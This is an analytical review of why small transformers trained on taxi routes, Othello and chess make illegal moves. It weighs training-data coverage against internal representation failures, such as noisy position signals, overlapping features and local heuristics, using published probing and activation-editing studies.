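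Such choices can change the results a great deal. Pruthi and colleagues counted two sequences as equivalent if their outputs matched on at least 1% of inputs, so that even weak overlaps would count. With that threshold, networks scored 4% on test sequences classed as having no equivalent in the training data. With a threshold of 95%, networks scored 84% on sequences classed this way, because many weaker overlaps went uncounted. The researchers had a good reason for choosing 1%, but someone who chose a threshold after seeing the scores could make coverage look decisive or almost irrelevant.

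The missing Othello opening offers a fairer test, because both data-based definitions existed independently of it. In Chang and colleagues' terms, every game that starts with C5 is uncovered. To turn it into a training game, one would have to replace a fragment with C5 in first place, and the training data contain no such fragment to compare with anything. The mismatch in positions that Pruthi and colleagues measure is infinite, because C5 never comes first in training. (Neither paper applies its definition to Othello. The calculation treats the set of legal moves as the output and each move as a part.)

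Both measures would suggest a high error rate, but the network's was at most about 0.05%. This doesn't refute Chang and colleagues, who say that success outside their covered set requires some other mechanism. One mechanism they name is reusing the same operation in different positions, which Othello often allows because its flipping rule is the same on every move. But if the network succeeds this way, reuse explains its success rather than coverage in their sense.

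Counting lines, by contrast, predicts too few errors. In 200,000 random games, the average line pattern occurs about 38,000 times. By a standard estimate of how often rare items reappear, patterns that occurred fewer than five times in training would show up in at most about 5.5% of new positions. Yet the models that Yuan and Søgaard trained on that many random games had legal-move error rates of 13.6% to 21.2%, so most of these errors must have come from something other than rare lines. This calculation treats positions as independent, and neither paper makes it.

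The likely reason is that the network receives only moves as input, so it has to work out the board before it can use a familiar line. Counting lines on the true board leaves out that step, as does counting whole states.

Researchers could instead find the parts by examining the trained network. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) took a similar approach with language models that had learned a board game through reinforcement learning. Probes separated legal boards from unreachable ones perfectly, partly because the numbers of pieces differed, but the models still proposed moves on the unreachable boards. When the researchers broke the activations down into recurring features, unreachable boards lay close to legal boards with similar simple lines, which suggests that lines are natural parts for these models.

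A density ratio over groups of boards with similar lines might then match the models' errors well. But the networks would form these groups during training, and a different network might form other groups from the same data, as the two picture-drawing networks apparently did. The explanation would depend mainly on why a network learned to group boards by lines, a question about representation learning, and coverage would explain only the errors that remain once the groups are known.

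Deliberately leaving a gap in the training data would avoid this circularity. A researcher could define the parts as lines on the board, discard every random Othello game in which a move traps discs along one chosen diagonal, and train a network on the rest. If the network learns each line separately, its errors on new games should cluster on that diagonal, like the picture-drawing network's errors in the missing range. If it applies one flipping rule across the whole board, it should handle that diagonal almost as well as other lines. No published study of a board-game model appears to have made this comparison.

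## What goes wrong inside the network

Which inputs a network treats as alike depends on what it learned, so this section looks at evidence from inside trained networks. In the most detailed study, Beckmann and colleagues worked out how the TaxiGPT trained on random walks represents its position, and traced most of its illegal turns to a weak and noisy position signal. Studies of Othello and chess models describe different faults, and some of their conclusions conflict with the taxi study.

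### The taxi model's map

Beckmann and colleagues averaged the network's activations over visits to each intersection. By matching new activations to the nearest average, they identified the taxi's position 99.7% of the time at layer 18, slightly better than the 98.1% they got with a linear probe. The averages also show how the network encodes each intersection. Subtracting the average over all visits to all intersections from one intersection's average gives a direction in activation space, which they call the intersection's feature.

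The position edits mentioned earlier tested whether the network uses these features. Suppose intersections X and T are each one turn from the destination, but the turn is different from each. The taxi drives to X, and at layer 11 the researchers subtract 1.5 times X's feature and add 1.5 times T's. If the network relies on these features, it should choose the turn that leads from T to the destination. It did so in 93.0% of 200 such scenes, compared with 8.0% when the researchers used the features of random intersections and 0% when they made no edit.

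The network also seems to encode where the streets lead. When the researchers inserted one intersection's feature and then gave the network a turn, the feature that grew most belonged to the correct next intersection for 76.6% of 8,934 streets. But this test can mislead. In a narrower model, a looser version of the score fell from 59.3% to 32.2% late in training, while the model's driving improved. Beckmann and colleagues put more trust in a probe that reads the next intersection from activations during ordinary rides. The probe was right 89.2% of the time.

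The network keeps a running estimate of its position, using its earlier estimates to compute each new one. Erasing all of them, as described earlier, leaves it mostly unable to track its position. On rides of about 30 moves, keeping only the most recent estimate restored accuracy to 60.0%, keeping the last six to 91.7%, and keeping the last twenty to 99.2%. Erasing the record of past turns but keeping the position estimates had little effect.

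The network's signal for the destination's direction, which the researchers call the goal compass, is separate from its position signal. After they removed the goal compass, the share of rides that reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%, but at least 99.5% of turns were still legal. Researchers looking for the cause of illegal turns can therefore concentrate on the position signal.

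### How a wrong intersection takes over

The position code has 4,516 intersection features, but each activation vector has only 1,600 dimensions, so the features must overlap, which is called superposition. They overlap more than they need to because 90% of the variation among them lies in 244 dimensions. The average angle between a feature and its nearest neighbour is 48.1°, whereas features that did not overlap would be at right angles.

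The overlap follows a pattern that Beckmann and colleagues call affordance packing. They sorted the intersections into 104 groups by which turns are legal at each one. For 91% of intersections, the network's feature for the intersection is closer to its own group's average than to any other group's. If the network confuses two intersections in the same group, its next turn will still be legal.

A short calculation shows how confusion arises. Let w be the strength of the activity along the true intersection's feature, and let c be the cosine of the angle between that feature and a wrong one. Because the two overlap, the true signal alone gives the wrong feature a reading of c × w. The rest of the activity, which the researchers call noise, adds some amount n to that reading. The wrong intersection has the stronger reading if

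c × w + n > w, or n > (1 − c) × w

When Beckmann and colleagues restored weak signals, they raised w to 509. At that strength, a wrong feature with a cosine of 0.38 needs n to exceed 316. If w falls to 244, it needs only 151. The typical noise on one feature is around 50 to 60 in mild cases, but with thousands of wrong intersections, a few will have readings well above that. As the signal weakens, intersections that have less and less in common with the true one can take over. (The source doesn't set out this inequality, which follows from its definitions.)

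Most such slips do no harm. In a typical harmless slip, w is 360, the wrong feature has a cosine of 0.65 with the true one, and the two intersections allow the same turns. The network usually recovers its position using earlier estimates. The wide model corrected 67.8% of slips within five moves.

To study the harmful cases, the researchers collected 1,681 illegal turns from their stress test of undisturbed rides between distant points. The table shows how they classified these turns, along with the shares in the detour test. The last column shows how much of the total probability on illegal turns in the stress test disappeared when the researchers removed the noise at layer 18 but kept the true signal.

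| Failure | What the position signal looks like | Stress test | Detour test | Illegal probability removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full corruption | The strongest feature belongs to an unrelated intersection | 28.7% | 49.0% | 63% |
| Fatal slip | The strongest feature belongs to a wrong but partly similar intersection | 24.7% | 32.7% | 80% |
| Silent slip | The true intersection is strongest, but wrong ones also promote illegal turns | 23.9% | 9.0% | 90% |
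| Give-up slip | A signal to stop the ride is active, and the noise is high | 16.2% | 9.2% | 74% |

In another 6.0% of the stress-test cases, the model gave illegal turns a total probability below 0.1%, but the test, which samples turns at random, happened to pick one. The remaining 0.5% fit no category.

Several experiments support this mechanism. Weakening the signal and adding noise made the network produce illegal turns from states where it had represented the location correctly. Pushing its activations towards a particular wrong intersection made its top-ranked turn illegal in up to 48% of cases, and that turn was always legal at the wrong intersection. A push of the same size in a random direction made the top-ranked turn illegal in 12% of cases.

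The evidence for silent slips is weaker than their share suggests. An illegal turn counts as a silent slip if it is legal at any of the 12 wrong intersections with the strongest readings. A given illegal turn is legal at about 32% of randomly chosen intersections, so at least one of the 12 would allow it about 99% of the time by chance. The 99% estimate is not from the source and assumes the 12 are independent. Better evidence comes from the wrong intersection with the strongest reading, which allowed the turn in 55% of silent slips, and from the effect of clearing the noise.

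### Why the signal weakens

Coverage helps explain where the position signal fails. In ordinary rides, it weakens as the destination gets farther away and strengthens as the ride gets longer. It drops sharply in the unfamiliar situations described earlier, at least 60 moves into a ride with at least 20 still to go.

Such states make up 0.1% of ordinary held-out rides and 5.4% of the stress test, a density ratio of 54 for the region. Because the 0.1% is rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere between 36 and 108. The region accounts for 57.4% of the illegal turns in the stress test, so a state inside it is about 24 times as likely to produce an illegal turn as a state outside it. This is the clustering the coverage explanation predicts.

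The ratio overstates how much damage the shift does. Suppose that the rate of illegal turns inside the region, and the rate outside it, are the same in ordinary rides as in the stress test. Moving from ordinary rides to the stress test would then multiply the overall rate by about 2.2, although a bound with a ratio of 54 permits a 54-fold increase. The other 42.6% of illegal turns happen outside the region, where the density ratio is slightly below 1. A finer division of states might show that many of those were also rare in training, but this division can't. (No source makes these calculations.)

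The researchers identified this region while studying the failures, so they may have chosen it to fit those failures. The detour test provides a partial check. When the threshold is loosened from 60 moves to 40, deep and distant states make up 0.4% of ordinary rides, 15.0% of the stress test and 32.3% of the detour test. The failures follow the same order, with an illegal turn in 8.5% of stress rides and 25.6% of detour rides.

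However, the region's share only doubles from the stress test to the detour test, while the share of rides with an illegal turn triples. This happens even though the detour test forces many of the turns, and all forced turns are legal. Something besides depth and distance must make detours harder. Beckmann and colleagues found that a single forced turn doesn't disturb the position signal more than a freely chosen one, so the damage must build up over the route.

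They identify two more influences on the signal. One is route surprise, the average negative log probability that the network gave to the turns so far. The signal is weaker on more surprising routes, and detour routes are more surprising than stress routes. Route surprise is close to a measure of prefix coverage, but it uses the network's own probability estimates instead of the true probabilities. Because it is an average over turns, it doesn't grow rapidly with the length of the ride, as the prefix ratio does.

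The other influence is crowding, the number of other intersection features whose cosine with the true one exceeds 0.5. Crowding depends on how the network arranged its features, so two equally rare states can differ in how likely they are to fail if only one is at a crowded intersection. The paper measures how crowding and surprise affect signal strength, but doesn't report how many illegal turns each causes.

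Crowding doesn't explain why some networks are more reliable than others. Beckmann and colleagues write that better models have less overlap between features. This holds between models trained on random walks and those trained on shortest paths, but the order is reversed among the three random-walk models. The wide model slips most often although its neighbouring features are the furthest apart, at an average angle of 48.1°, and the narrow model trained with next-latent prediction slips least although its features are the closest together, at 42.2°. The position code in the wide model also barely uses most of the 1,600 dimensions, so lack of room can hardly be why that model fails.

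The destination also affects the position signal, even though the taxi's position doesn't depend on where it is going. When the researchers kept the route fixed and replaced a nearby destination with a distant one, the signal weakened in 86.5% of cases. They suspect the network learned this adjustment but don't know what purpose it serves. Swapping the destination also changes how probable the route is, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of distance.

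### A repair that supplies the answer

If the network has a good map but loses track of its position, supplying its true position should help. Beckmann and colleagues added the true intersection's feature at layer 11 after every turn, without retraining the network. The share of stress rides with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, eliminating about two thirds of the failures. Detour success rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, eliminating only about a quarter of the failures, though a detour ride must also stop at its destination to count as a success. The compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

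The edit gives the network the taxi's position but not the streets that leave that intersection. The network had to supply those itself, and it usually did, even on long, strange routes. This is good evidence that it had learned the legal turns and could use them on unfamiliar routes. So a shortage of data about the streets themselves can't explain most of these failures.

Such an edit doesn't show that the network could have found its position by itself. Neither does clearing the noise, since the researchers had to know the true intersection to choose which part of the signal to keep. The training data may have contained too few long rides to distant destinations for the network to learn to track its position reliably on them. Beckmann and colleagues suggest training on more such rides. But the narrower models that made six passes through the same rides did about as well on the stress test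 without help, so much of the fault could be removed without new data.

One of their smaller experiments comes closer to a repair that doesn't require knowing where the taxi is. In give-up slips, the activations are unusually large overall. The researchers reduced the excess activity to a normal level everywhere except in the position and stopping signals. This lowered the probability of an illegal turn by 15.2 percentage points more than random edits of the same size did. The test used only 32 prefixes, all from give-up slips, which account for about a sixth of failures.

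A similar repair might work for silent slips, where the true intersection already has the strongest reading. The edit would strengthen whichever feature is strongest and suppress the rest. It would also make fatal slips worse, so its overall effect would show how much of the missing position information the network still has.

### One board or many local rules

The taxi study describes one position estimate that the rest of the network uses. Nanda described Othello-GPT in much the same way in *Actually Othello-GPT has a linear emergent world*, with many early circuits that together compute one board and many later circuits that use it. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) give a less tidy account in their interim report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, arguing that the network probably computes the board with many independent rules, each of which covers a small area and is often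 but not always right.

Under one such rule, a neuron pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "opponent's disc" when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule ignores the colours of the discs on B4 and C4, so it sometimes fires when it shouldn't. The network then takes more layers to reach the correct colours. Across many games, the network's record of a square often changed back and forth from layer to layer, as one would expect if the network were adding together the outputs of many imperfect rules.

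The network also has local rules for choosing moves. On an Othello board, 1,036 line patterns can make a move legal. For 75.2% of them, a single neuron in layers 4 to 6 detected the pattern almost perfectly. Switching off one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the move it supports by 1.5% on average and barely affected other moves.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea more systematically in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They fitted a small decision tree to each neuron to predict its activity from the content of the squares, the latest move and the latest flips. The trees, limited to four yes-or-no questions in a row, explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5.

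They then switched off the neurons associated with one line pattern. Outside the central 16 squares, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, and in 0.76% of positions where a different pattern did. The neurons evidently matter for the patterns they detect, but in most positions the network still had other ways to find the move. Singh and colleagues also point to earlier work on circuits that track flipped discs across the whole board and don't follow local rules.

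These results are compatible with a single board representation. The trees take the board as input, and trees fitted to the probe's reading of the board worked about as well as trees fitted to the true one. Many local rules could write to a shared board in the early layers, and others could read it in layers 5 and 6. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes such a combination in a model trained on Sudoku solutions. The model organises the state by rows, columns and boxes, and has dedicated neurons that detect when a particular deduction is available.

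Errors should spread differently under the two accounts. If the later layers all read one board, a single disc with the wrong colour should affect every move that depends on it, whereas if each move has its own rules and no shared record, an error should usually affect only one move. The edits by Li and colleagues suggest a shared board, because changing one square updated the whole set of legal moves almost perfectly. However, those edits tested boards that the researchers installed, and the network's own rare mistakes might look different.

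Othello-GPT has eight layers and TaxiGPT has 48, which may explain part of the contrast between them. One reader points out in a comment under the Othello post that a transformer can't use its finished board from an earlier move to compute the current one, because the finished board appears only in a late layer, after the layers that would need it have run. The transformer has to rely on partly computed boards instead. Another reader argues that even a neat algorithm would look like many unrelated local checks if a network ran all its steps in parallel.

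Lin and colleagues suggest that Othello-GPT's remaining mistakes may be rare cases that its local rules handle badly, which would fit the coverage explanation. They did not test this, and there is some reason to doubt it. In the earlier count of line patterns, rare lines could account for fewer than half of the illegal predictions from models trained on 200,000 games.

*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured the total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves at each stage of the game. It stays low but grows with the move number, reaching 7.1% at move 58. This suggests that something other than rarity is involved, because most random games last nearly the full 60 moves, so the training data contain about as many late positions as early ones. But late boards are much more varied, and the network has to account for many more flips to work them out, so sparser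 coverage of individual boards and a harder computation could both contribute.

### States that allow the same moves

A network that predicts only the next move gains little immediate benefit from distinguishing two states with the same legal moves. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, which also studies Othello, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue that sequence models tend to merge such states. Their evidence comes from an inductive bias probe, which tests what the network learns from a small amount of new training. Unlike the probes described so far, it doesn't read the network's activations.

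The procedure starts by giving each state a random label, 0 or 1. The researchers train the network briefly on a few prefixes labelled by their states, then record which labels it predicts for other prefixes. They repeat this with many sets of random labels. No single prediction is right or wrong, because the few examples don't determine the labels of other states. What matters is which prefixes receive the same prediction, and two scores measure this:

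respecting state = P(same prediction | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

A network that treats prefixes alike when, and only when, they lead to the same state should score well on both respecting state and distinguishing it. An uninformative model scores 0 on each measure, and a perfect one scores 1. A transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. An identical transformer without Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not made the board a more natural basis for new tasks. In four other architectures, Othello training raised the score for respecting state and lowered the score for distinguishing it.

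The researchers also tried a much simpler world, a line of five positions where each token is a step left, a step right or no movement. Ten million training tokens give about two million visits per position on average, and the transformer's top predictions were always legal. Yet it scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. Every state was abundantly covered, so a lack of data about the states can't explain these scores.

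To see what the networks grouped together instead, Vafa and colleagues split pairs of different states into those with the same legal next moves and those with different ones. Every model was more likely to give two different states the same prediction if they had the same legal moves. In a related test, they trained models to output the board itself. These models often output a wrong board that still had the correct set of legal moves.

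Similarity between states could produce part of this pattern. Two Othello boards with the same legal moves probably have more discs in common than two boards picked at random, so a network with an accurate board representation might also treat them more alike. On the five-position line, the three middle positions share the same legal moves. They are 1.3 steps apart on average, while pairs with different legal moves are 2.3 steps apart. (Both averages are simple counts that the paper doesn't give.)

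The taxi study found the same tendency but drew a different conclusion. TaxiGPT places intersections with the same legal turns close together, yet still represents nearly all of them distinctly. The two results may be compatible, because a network examined early in training would seem to merge states that it later learns to separate. In the narrower model that Beckmann and colleagues examined at intervals, the features gave exactly the right set of legal turns for 98.0% of intersections after 3,000 updates, but only 21.8% of intersections passed their test for reliable identification. By 300,000 updates, 99.6% passed.

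Some of the Othello models in the 2025 paper may be at such an early stage. The paper reports in one place that about 90% of their predictions are legal, and in another that nearly 100% are. If the lower figure is right, these models are far less accurate than the original Othello-GPT, which errs on 0.01% of predictions. The tests also measure different things. Editing the position signal shows what the network uses for the task it was trained on, while the inductive bias probe shows what it uses when it learns a new one. A network could rely on the board to predict moves and still learn new labels from some easier feature.

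### Does a chess model use the board?

The findings conflict most sharply on whether models make illegal moves because their record of the state is wrong or because they fail to use a correct one. In at least half of TaxiGPT's illegal turns, the strongest position reading is wrong. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their chess models, the board a probe reads has no causal role in predicting the next move.

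Part of the paper's case rests on the illegal moves provoked by the opponent that tries to disrupt the probe's reading. The paper reports a ratio for each model but defines it in two incompatible ways. The table's caption defines it as the share of these illegal moves that are legal on the board as the probe reads it, while the text defines it as the share that are illegal on that board.

The ratios are low for models trained on large data sets, and the paper concludes from this that the opponent did not succeed by misleading the probe. Only the caption's definition supports that conclusion. Under it, a low ratio means that few of the illegal moves are legal on the probe's board, so the probe usually had the relevant squares right and the model made an illegal move anyway. Under the definition in the text, a low ratio would mean that most of the illegal moves were legal on the probe's board,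 as one would expect if a wrong board had caused them. The caption is therefore probably correct, and the 5.1% figure quoted near the beginning relies on its definition.

On that reading, the ratio is the share of illegal moves that would have been legal on the board the probe found, and it falls as training data increase. For next-token models trained on random games, it is 38.6% with 500,000 games, 27.9% with two million and 14.4% with ten million. A faulty record of the board may have caused these errors, and more data seem to remove them faster than other errors. The paper doesn't draw this conclusion, and some of the moves may match the probe's board by coincidence.

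The paper's other evidence comes from gradients. At the last layer, it calculates which changes in the activations would most quickly increase the error of the move prediction and of the board reading. The two directions were almost at right angles in all 24 models, and the paper infers that the two tasks use independent parts of the activations.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because a next-token model's error in a given position depends largely on which of several legal moves the player happened to choose, and the board doesn't determine that choice. The two gradients could therefore be almost unrelated even if the network had used the board to find the legal moves. This objection applies less to the models trained to spread their probability over all legal moves, and those models gave similar results.

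The more important doubt may be the earlier one, that a last-layer probe may find only a leftover copy of the board. In TaxiGPT, edits to the position worked best at layer 11 of 48. Matching activations to intersection averages worked best at layer 18 and less well in deeper layers. In Othello-GPT, Baldwin's replacement boards also worked best in the middle layers.

Silent slips suggest another way to reconcile the two studies. In these failures, weaker signals from wrong intersections push the network towards an illegal turn even though the true intersection has the strongest reading. A probe that outputs only its best guess would therefore get the position right. The chess probes also output only the most likely content of each square, so interference in the record could cause an illegal move even when the probe reads the board correctly.

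Balogh and Jelasity base their causal claim on gradients and attacks, so editing the board representation in the middle layers of the chess models would help settle whether the models use it. If the predicted moves followed the edited board, the network would be using a board that the last-layer tests missed. Removing weaker, conflicting readings of the board when a model predicts an illegal move would then show whether chess models fail the same way as the taxi model.
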